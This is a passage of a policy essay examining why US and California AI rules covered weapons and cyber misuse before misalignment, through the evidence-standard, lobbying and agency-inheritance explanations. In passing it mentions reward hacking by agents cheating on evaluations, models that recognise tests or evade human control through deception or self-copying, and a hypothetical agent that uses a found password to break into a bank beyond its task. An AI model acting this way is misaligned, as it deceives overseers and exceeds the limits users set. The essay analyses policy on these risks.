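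Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of proof favours action on dangers that are easy to measure or have happened before. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions and broke apart on its tenth. Engineers had discounted warnings before that flight, partly because of the earlier successes. A regulator who waited for observed harm would not have acted before the disaster.

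Casper and colleagues also argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that poor evidence may justify delaying a ban. But a duty to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents produces the evidence that officials lack, so it makes little sense to wait for evidence before imposing one. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of 15 such measures, and the United States had adopted one, an AI governance institute.

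Both groups want developers to disclose more, but they disagree, mainly about mandatory duties based on rough criteria. Bommasani and colleagues object that no solid evidence supports the computing-power thresholds in current rules. Casper and colleagues reply that a badly placed threshold for a reporting duty gives some companies extra paperwork, which they consider trivial compared with the risks. They may underestimate this burden, because paperwork is a greater burden for a small developer than for Google. Still, the argument for requiring less evidence is much stronger for a reporting duty than for a ban.

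*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, counts prediction, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. Under that standard, a well-designed experiment on misalignment could support a rule before misalignment had hurt anyone.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may arrive first. The report treats scams, intimate images made without consent, bias and privacy violations as harms that already occur. It groups loss of control with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, as risks with less evidence and more disagreement among experts.

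In early 2025, a large international panel did not rank the evidence for AI-assisted bioweapons clearly above the evidence for loss of control, which is a problem for the argument that misuse was regulated first because it was easier to prove. A strict standard of evidence would have ruled out regulating either risk, and some politicians used such a standard to oppose weapons rules. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties.

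### The "demonstrable risks" mandate

When the US government announced on 3 June 2025 that it was renaming its AI testing centre CAISI, it included a standard of evidence in the centre's remit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs the centre to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

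On its face, this is the best single piece of evidence for the explanation. Officials named weapons and cyber misuse, left out misalignment, and gave demonstrability as the reason. But the statement doesn't define "demonstrable", which could mean that someone has already shown the risk to be real, or only that a test could show it. The phrase "such as" also leaves the list open, so CAISI could add misalignment without a new instruction.

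The division of work between agencies explains the rest of the statement at least as well as the strength of the evidence for each risk. The list omits nuclear weapons, although few dangers are better established, probably because CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, which leaves nuclear weapon design to the Energy Department. CAISI's tasks in the statement also include looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. Covert behaviour by a model is close to misalignment, but the statement treats it as something an adversary might have planted.

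By November 2026 the centre had a new name but still used the same wording. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its page on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) website, listed the same three examples of demonstrable risks. The page also featured a research post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. An agent that cheats to get a better score is reward hacking, so the centre was already studying a form of misalignment that it didn't list among its examples.

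### Biology, where the policy came first

The rules on biological misuse came before good trials did, which suggests that officials did not wait for proof. The 2023 executive order set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At the time, public studies with human participants had mostly tested whether AI helped people find information or write plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that hands-on laboratory studies remained rare, and that those that existed were very small or short. It describes the policy discussion as having relied mainly on theoretical projections.

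Their own trial began on 26 June 2025, about three weeks after the Commerce Department listed biosecurity as a demonstrable risk. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

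To complete the core sequence, a participant had to succeed at cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The measured marginal effect of AI was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, but a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were too low to give the trial much chance of detecting a moderate effect. By their calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual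 threshold for statistical significance. A statistical model that pooled the tasks after the trial estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. A factor below 1 would mean that AI reduced success.

Tests on a computer produced a much clearer effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Answering questions is evidently easier than laboratory work such as keeping cells alive. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

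The laboratory result also covers only the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. A trial with 2026 models might well find a larger effect, but that wouldn't support the explanation, because officials couldn't have relied on it in 2023.

A looser version of the explanation could still be true. Officials may have been satisfied with benchmark scores, expert warnings and the history of biological attacks. Those are reasonable grounds for a duty to report, which, as Casper and colleagues rightly argue, needs less proof than a ban. But there are also some expert warnings and indirect tests for misalignment. Defenders of the explanation therefore have to show that the early evidence on biology was stronger by enough to explain why misuse was regulated first, which is much harder than pointing to a missing trial.

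### Persuasion, where the evidence came first

AI persuasion is an opposite case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Participants usually rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the statement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters.

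The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI system can deliver. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether participants felt their partner had lied.

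In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI system or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. This directly measures AI's marginal effect, because it compares AI with the people who already do the job. The result is also far clearer than any in the biology trial.

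Some federal rules apply to AI persuasion in particular circumstances. The Federal Communications Commission decided in 2024 that existing restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive advertising whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and people who do political work for foreign governments generally have to register with the Justice Department. CAISI's instructions mention "malign foreign influence", but only in connection with adversaries' AI systems. None of these would apply to an American company's chatbot that argues honestly by text message for a tax policy on behalf of an American client. No federal rule appears to limit how persuasive an AI system may be, or to require developers to measure it.

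The document counts by Hung and colleagues can't settle the matter, because they group targeted manipulation with fraud and scams. That combined category has more mentions than weapons and cyber misuse, so Congress and the agencies have not ignored deception. But they seem to have left alone skilled persuasion that breaks no existing law.

There are several reasons for caution about this case. The study appeared only in June 2026, which gave lawmakers little time to respond, although other researchers had already found that chatbots could shift political views. A conversation that raises money for children is also not a harm. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers found no lasting effect on donations. The final reason has more to do with inherited law than with proof. The US Constitution strongly protects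 political speech, so a rule against persuasive argument might not survive in court however good the evidence was.

### When severity lowers the proof required

A defender of the explanation can reply that officials don't demand the same proof for every danger. Ziosi and colleagues note that an international safety standard defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. A 50% chance of 2,000 deaths and a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths. An official might reasonably want solid evidence before restricting a chatbot that annoys people, but act on a small probability of an epidemic.

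Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, defends related priorities in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He wants governments to concentrate on AI that lets people do what was previously impossible or open only to a few well-funded groups. His leading examples are bioweapons and autonomous cyberattacks. He thinks misinformation is a familiar problem that existing law can handle with modest changes. On this view, it makes sense that policymakers addressed biological risks despite weak evidence and left out persuasion despite strong evidence.

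But an AI system that nobody can stop could plausibly do as much damage as an epidemic, so severity should lower the proof required for misalignment as well as for bioweapons. To justify regulating misuse first on grounds of expected harm, officials would also have to consider loss of control much less likely than a biological attack. They may, but they have little to base that estimate on. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject probability estimates for risks from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate them. The security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed did give estimates, but their median view does not support putting misalignment second on grounds of expected harm.

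### Agencies bring their own tests of evidence

Who supplied the evidence helps explain the biology case. S. 5616, a Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress, bases its findings about the danger of AI-assisted weapons on statements by government bodies, including the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies, and senior officials at the Energy Department and CISA. Congress could hear about weapons from people whose job was to understand them. Much of what those people know is also secret. Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, says that knowledge of how hostile groups seek these capabilities is classified. An outside scientist can't easily check such evidence, but a senator may find it more convincing than a published trial.

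Different agencies also accept different kinds of proof. A drug regulator normally expects controlled trials, while an intelligence agency has to work from fragmentary evidence and may warn of an attack because its analysts think an enemy has the means and the motive. Policymakers took up biological misuse mainly as a security problem, so a credible account of what a terrorist might do with a chatbot was enough at first. If a body that expected controlled trials had decided which risks counted as demonstrable, a result like Hong and colleagues' might have kept biology off the list until a larger trial found an effect.

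No established agency had a comparable way of judging misalignment. A drug regulator would ask for a trial with a measurable outcome, but researchers still disagree about what to measure. So officials may describe misuse as easier to prove partly because older agencies had already settled what counts as proof of it. To the extent that this is true, the evidence-standard explanation depends on institutional inheritance.

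The dependence is only partial, since a model that recognises a test would confuse any agency, old or new. Countries can also build new bodies that study different things. Several of the researchers on the persuasion study work at the UK AI Security Institute, which is only a few years old and had no inherited responsibility for political argument. Similarly, if CAISI's work on cheating agents leads to a test that engineers trust, officials could add misalignment to the list of demonstrable risks without changing the standard.

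## The argument that industry lobbying shaped which risks are covered

Some of those who want proof before regulation, including a16z, also have money at stake. According to the lobbying explanation, such investors and companies influenced which risks the rules cover and how binding they are.

General hostility to regulation can't by itself explain why governments regulated misuse first. A company that dislikes all rules would resist a duty to test for bioweapons as much as a duty to test for deception, and if it succeeded there would be fewer rules of both kinds. Lobbying explains the order only if it held back misalignment rules in particular, which it could have done in several ways. Companies may have given officials a ready-made list of risks that put misuse first. Investors and trade groups may have persuaded lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Or opponents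 may have blocked the new agencies that misalignment rules needed.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry tried to influence US policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues officials consider, and 13 described direct advocacy. The experts worried about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Rules that covered misuse but neglected misalignment would be an example of the third concern. But these were opinions, and the interviews did not measure whether the industry's efforts changed any rule.

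### The risks in the companies' own frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out when a model would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI followed in December with a draft Preparedness Framework, and officials could copy from both documents.

Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's draft both covered more than misuse. Anthropic's set thresholds for catastrophic misuse and for early signs that a model could act autonomously, such as by copying itself to new servers. OpenAI's covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Autonomy differs from misalignment, but it is one of the abilities that would make loss of control possible.

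A government that copied OpenAI's whole list would have written rules on autonomy and persuasion as well as on weapons and hacking, but federal officials concentrated on weapons and hacking. The older agencies can explain that selection in a way the companies' list can't, because weapons and hacking were the two items on the list that large federal bodies already worked on.

California lawmakers copied the frameworks more closely in SB 1047, the state's frontier AI bill. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) described the safety plans the bill required as broadly similar to its own policy and to those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. The bill also covered harm by AI systems acting autonomously. So a bill that stayed close to the companies' template covered both misuse and misalignment.

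OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework came closer to putting misuse first. It dropped persuasion and moved long-range autonomy to a group of risks the company would study without firm thresholds, although it added AI self-improvement to the main list. But by then the federal government had been focusing on weapons for at least two years.

### Rules on use and rules on development

The demand to regulate use distinguishes misuse from misalignment much more sharply. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues for a16z that no single law governs how computers are built, but the law does punish someone who commits a crime with one, and AI should be no different. Two months earlier, Microsoft and a16z had asked for regulation focused on "the application and misuse of technology" in a joint statement, *AI for startups* (2024).

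If a thief tells an AI agent to break into a bank, a rule on harmful use easily covers the case, because the thief chose the harm. But suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile a client's accounts, and the agent finds an old password in an email and uses it to enter the bank's systems and fetch a missing statement. The bookkeeper's request was lawful. The company that trained the agent was better able to prevent the break-in, but a strict version of the position leaves training alone. Lawmakers who adopted that version would exclude most misalignment from the law, however much evidence of it later appeared.

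A milder version would still allow some rules that address misalignment. For example, lawmakers could require a hospital to supervise the agents it uses, which would regulate use but still reduce harm from misalignment. In its later plan for federal legislation, a16z also included a national standard for model transparency, which would apply to developers, alongside punishment for harmful uses and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks.

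There are also practical arguments for this position. In the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues contend that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete. They also worry about the effect on open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to use and modify. These concerns deserve an answer whatever a16z's financial interest, but none of them is a reason to think misalignment is less dangerous than misuse.

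Anthropic used nearly the same comparison in its letter and reached the opposite conclusion. It wrote that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, a court would rightly not blame the manufacturer, who had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse, so Anthropic argued that it has a duty to investigate how people might use its model and to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic's example was misuse, but the reasoning applies at least as well to misalignment, where the developer's training may be the main cause of the harm.

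It is hard to tell how much a16z's campaign added. Perault appeals to how governments have traditionally regulated technology, and lawyers who had spent their careers on computer crime probably found the idea natural before any investor suggested it. To the extent that the lobbying succeeded, it may have done so because it recommended legal categories the government had already inherited.

### SB 1047 and the Frontier Model Division

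SB 1047 is the best documented case of companies opposing a new AI agency. California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Later versions applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans and test for the ability to cause "critical harms". These included mass casualties from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm by a model acting with little human oversight. Developers also had to be able to shut down the models they controlled, a direct precaution against loss of control.

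The bill thus put misuse and autonomous harm under the same duties and proposed a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the Division would have belonged to the state's technology department and reviewed annual reports in which developers certified their compliance. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection placed it in the Government Operations Agency, with the Attorney General responsible for enforcement, and proposed putting it under a new Board of Frontier Models. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, would have had a state body overseeing misalignment.

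On 23 July 2024 Anthropic told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes, including abolishing the Division. It argued that the Division would have a broad but vague mandate in a field without settled methods, and no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. As evidence, it said that its own leaders had spent months writing the Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted to make companies publish their plans and hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, instead of having officials enforce standards before any harm occurred.

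Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the amendments. The table compares them with the changes Anthropic had requested.

| Provision | Bill in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | Bill after 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division | Abolish it and let the Government Operations Agency raise the size threshold | No Division; the Government Operations Agency updates the threshold, issues safety guidance and regulates auditors |
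| Penalties before any harm | Available to the state | Only for failures to write, publish or follow a plan, false statements, or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for violations that create an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Reasonable care, judged partly by the quality of the plan | Reasonable care, judged partly by the quality of the plan |
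| Safety plans | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions | Published with redactions and sent to the Attorney General |
| Uniform prices for models and computing | Required | Remove | Removed |

Anthropic got much, but not all, of what it wanted. The Board remained and expanded from five members to nine, with added expertise in CBRN weapons, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and AI safety. The rules for auditors became binding, whereas the Division could only have issued guidance.

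The letter shows that Anthropic asked for the Division's removal, but not that its request was decisive. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the removal to feedback from stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes Wiener as saying that he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made the Assembly more likely to pass it.

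Other companies remained opposed. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that Google and Meta disapproved of the bill and that a16z loudly opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the issue. Anthropic wrote in late August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that it was not certain of this.

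The transfer of the Division's duties to the Government Operations Agency supports the inheritance argument, even though lobbying helped bring it about. The agency oversees matters such as the state's purchasing, personnel and technology. It had no more experience of frontier models than a new Division would have had, so the transfer wouldn't have answered an objection based only on lack of expertise. Opponents seem to have disliked the creation of a new body more than the duties themselves, and Mahoney and Thelen would expect layering under those conditions.

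Losing the Division also left a larger gap in oversight of misalignment than of misuse. The FBI and CISA could still respond to an attack on a Californian water company, but neither was responsible for keeping a developer's own model under control. Lobbying that weakened oversight of both risks equally could therefore still leave misuse better covered, if older agencies already dealt with it.

### Two readings of the veto

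The legislature passed the amended bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters of the lobbying explanation can find plenty to cite in his veto message. Newsom (2024) begins his case by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warns against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, thanked him and claimed that the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber 2024). Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), from another of the bill's co-sponsors, presented the veto as a defeat for efforts to hold Big Tech accountable.

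Newsom's message also supports the evidence-standard explanation. He wrote that any Californian law must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and objected that the bill lacked an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. He praised the US AI Safety Institute for working on guidance against "demonstrable risks to public safety". Eight months later, the Commerce Department used the phrase "demonstrable risks" in new instructions for the institute. But Newsom did not ask for proof of harm, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

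Newsom objected that the bill ignored smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous as large ones. This fits the lobbying explanation poorly, because a governor repeating a16z's arguments would be unlikely to suggest that small developers needed more regulation. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is much closer to the demand to regulate use. He called for severe consequences for "bad actors" but did not discuss AI systems acting without human oversight, although the bill covered them.

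Newsom's message doesn't show which reasons persuaded him. A governor who had given in to the industry would probably still cite science, because that sounds better than citing campaign donors. The narrower law he signed in 2025 doesn't settle the question either. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and created no new AI regulator. This resembles what Anthropic had requested in 2024, which supports the lobbying explanation, but the law also followed an expert report that Newsom had commissioned, which suggests that he did want more evidence.

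### The executive order that Trump postponed

The federal order of June 2026 on voluntary model-sharing is a more recent test of this argument, and both the draft and the final text are public. Officials spent weeks negotiating it after Mythos appeared. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May.

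Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that between the evening before the ceremony and that morning, Trump spoke with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March. Sacks feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice, or that a later president would make it mandatory. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

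There is some doubt about how much the calls mattered. Musk denied pressing for the delay, according to PYMNTS. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation", in which case the callers may only have strengthened a view he already held. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions another report that he was annoyed because several companies planned to send junior executives instead of their chief executives. Still, the order collapsed within hours of the calls, after officials had agreed on a text and invited the guests, which is unusually direct evidence of influence.

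Trump signed a revised AI cybersecurity order on 2 June without a ceremony. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30. The lobbying firm BGR reports that some in the industry had wanted 14, and that the only other notable change was the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted. Sacks supported the new version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Downsized AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to the vice president, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks had "lost the war" because Trump had signed practically the same document.

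The draft and the signed order are most alike in the risk they cover. Both measure only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and rule out mandatory licensing. Neither mentions biological weapons or loss of control. So the calls shortened the government's access to a model, but they did not move the order away from misalignment, because the draft never included it.

Companies may have influenced the draft before it leaked, since officials had briefed them on it. The clause against licensing, for example, followed an argument inside the White House over Hassett's comparison with the FDA. But it is hard to see why a company hoping to avoid oversight would steer officials towards cyber risk, since reviews of cyber capabilities were the ones most likely to delay its best models that year. The government's alarm over Mythos is a more obvious reason for the focus on cyber.

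### Companies and money on both sides

Calling the participants in these disputes "industry" is misleading because their positions differ and have shifted over time. Anthropic asked California to drop a new agency in 2024 and supported federal model testing in 2026. Musk publicly backed SB 1047, then reportedly opposed a much weaker federal order two years later. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that by June 2026 the company was urging the government to preserve CAISI's role in testing models. A company that lobbies to preserve a civilian testing body helps maintain an institution that could later take responsibility for misalignment.

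Spending figures are therefore a poor guide to what the money was meant to achieve. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, reports that Anthropic's federal lobbying rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Over that period Anthropic favoured more federal testing than Sacks did, so adding its spending to Meta's would not show how hard companies had pushed against rules.

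Campaign money is similarly divided. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It is a network of super PACs, US political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These sums may make lawmakers more cautious about AI bills in general, but they are not evidence that donors objected more to rules on misalignment than to rules on weapons.

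Public opinion is better evidence that someone was holding regulation back. A Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, published in May 2026 and described by Kahn, found that 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. That week, more than 60 conservative figures, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to require such testing. The signed order doesn't require testing or give the government power to block models. The Institute's wording may have raised the numbers, but the lobbying explanation predicts a gap this wide between voters and policy. However, the gap concerns how firm the rules are rather than which risks they cover. A question about threats to national security probably makes people think of hackers and weapons before it makes them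 think of a model that deceives its operator.

### Chip export controls

Chip controls can test whether an existing agency protects a rule from lobbying. The Bureau of Industry and Security already had the powers it needed to impose them. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train frontier models, had a great deal of Chinese revenue to lose and lobbied hard against them.

The export rules were binding from the start. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the US Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just below the limits. The Bureau tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply.

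In 2025 the rules began to loosen. That January the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to much of the world. Nvidia publicly attacked it, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. The government also began requiring a licence for the H20 in April, but reversed course in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. In August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share, while its newest chips stayed off limits.

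Having an agency in place did not protect the rule. The Bureau answers to the president, so a company with access to the president can get a licence policy changed without persuading Congress. Concerns about trade and keeping China dependent on American chips also influenced these decisions, so lobbying was probably not the only cause.

But the Bureau kept its powers, and the government could use them again. In June 2026, soon after Trump signed the weakened order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. Horizon notes that neither the order nor the accompanying national security memorandum had mentioned export controls. Months of argument over a new process had produced a 30-day voluntary review, while an older law let the government impose a binding restriction within weeks, and lift it just as quickly, without a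 vote in Congress.

An agency therefore seems to make rules easier to impose without making them much harder to remove. This benefit is smaller than the inheritance argument might suggest, but efforts to regulate misalignment lack it. Nvidia had to keep lobbying year after year because the Bureau could always issue another rule, while opponents of California's Frontier Model Division had to defeat it only once.

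### Whether the missing agency is a cause or a result

According to the inheritance argument, rules on misalignment came later partly because no agency existed to handle it. But if lobbying prevented lawmakers from creating that agency, its absence would be part of how lobbying delayed the rules, not a separate explanation for the delay.

The California case supports this objection. Lawmakers had enough votes to pass a bill that would have created a new agency. A leading AI company asked them in writing to remove the agency, and three weeks later they did. Explaining California's lack of a misalignment regulator by saying that it had inherited none leaves out this removal, which was the most important event.

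Defenders of the inheritance explanation can reply that the older agencies never had to overcome lobbying by AI companies. Congress built the government's nuclear weapons bureaucracy in the 1940s and passed the main Cold War export control law in 1949, before AI companies existed. Lobbying might explain why no agency covers misalignment, but it can't explain why several already covered weapons. A complete explanation of why misuse came first has to account for both risks, so it still needs the older agencies to explain the regulation of misuse.

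Congress might not have created a federal AI agency even with the industry's support. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the United States should set up an agency to license the most capable AI models, but Congress did not create one. The ordinary difficulty of passing a major bill may have been enough to prevent it. Still, lobbying can work without a visible fight, because members of Congress who expect a well-funded campaign against a new regulator may never put much effort into proposing one. Altman's support for an agency also did not commit a16z or Meta to backing one.

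Lobbying also has trouble explaining why some risks were regulated before others. The chip controls and the 2026 cyber order, which concern weapons, cyberattacks or rival states, met some of the fiercest resistance. If resistance determined which risks came first, these rules should have been among the last to appear. But the chip controls came before almost everything else, and the cyber order survived with a shorter review period.

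Lobbying is more likely to explain why so many of the rules are voluntary and why no new regulator exists to write firmer ones. Its effects would be easiest to separate from those of inheritance if the large developers stopped opposing rules on misalignment. Binding rules should then follow fairly soon if lobbying had been the main obstacle, but if the main obstacle had been the lack of an agency, lawmakers would still have to decide who would write the rules, test the models and enforce the results.

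## Whether US federal tasks followed existing agencies

Two US presidents have issued orders on who in government should examine frontier models, and these orders are a good test of the inheritance argument. An order can mention a risk in its definitions or statement of purpose without requiring anyone to act on it, or it can give a particular official a task and a deadline. If the argument is right, the orders should assign tasks on weapons and cyber misuse to agencies that already worked on those risks. They may mention misalignment, but should require little work on it.

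### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main category was the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of what such a model might do: make it much easier for non-experts to obtain CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" (Federal Register, 2023).

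The third example comes close to loss of control, and the definition treats it as equal to weapons and hacking, but the tasks give it less weight. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had to advise the president on regulating such models. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for hacking. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage cyber risks from AI.

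The order's provisions on testing, infrastructure and weapons gave no agency a comparable task on AI systems evading human control. No agency had to build a test for deception or recommend how to respond to a model that escaped oversight.

The order came closest to addressing loss of control when it told Commerce to make developers report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, developers had to include any results on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself. People could lose control of a model that copies itself, so the government might have learned something useful from those results. But a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it, and the order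 did not direct anyone to act on the results.

The third example also had little effect on which companies had to report. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to every model above the order's computing thresholds, whether or not the model was capable of deception.

One sentence in the definition suggests that its drafters were thinking of misuse throughout. Under it, a model still counts as dual-use if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from taking advantage of its unsafe capabilities. This fits the case of a user who wants a weapon, but not that of a model that hides its behaviour from its own operator, where no user is trying to exploit the model.

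The order relied on older laws to bind companies. The reporting duty used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry for national defence. The cloud rules used emergency powers and built on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. Unlike the emergency, which required a foreign hacker, the Defense Production Act does not require a culprit, so Commerce could arguably have used it to demand far more information about deception. But no agency had staff who knew what to ask. This supports the inheritance argument's claim about expertise better than its claim about legal categories.

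### The October 2024 memorandum

A year later Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing of frontier models among agencies. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had the same deadline for tests of nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department had to report on the nuclear and radiological tests and recommend any corrective action needed to protect classified information under the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the US AI Safety Institute, then about a year old, had 210 days to jointly plan classified tests for chemical and biological weapons risks.

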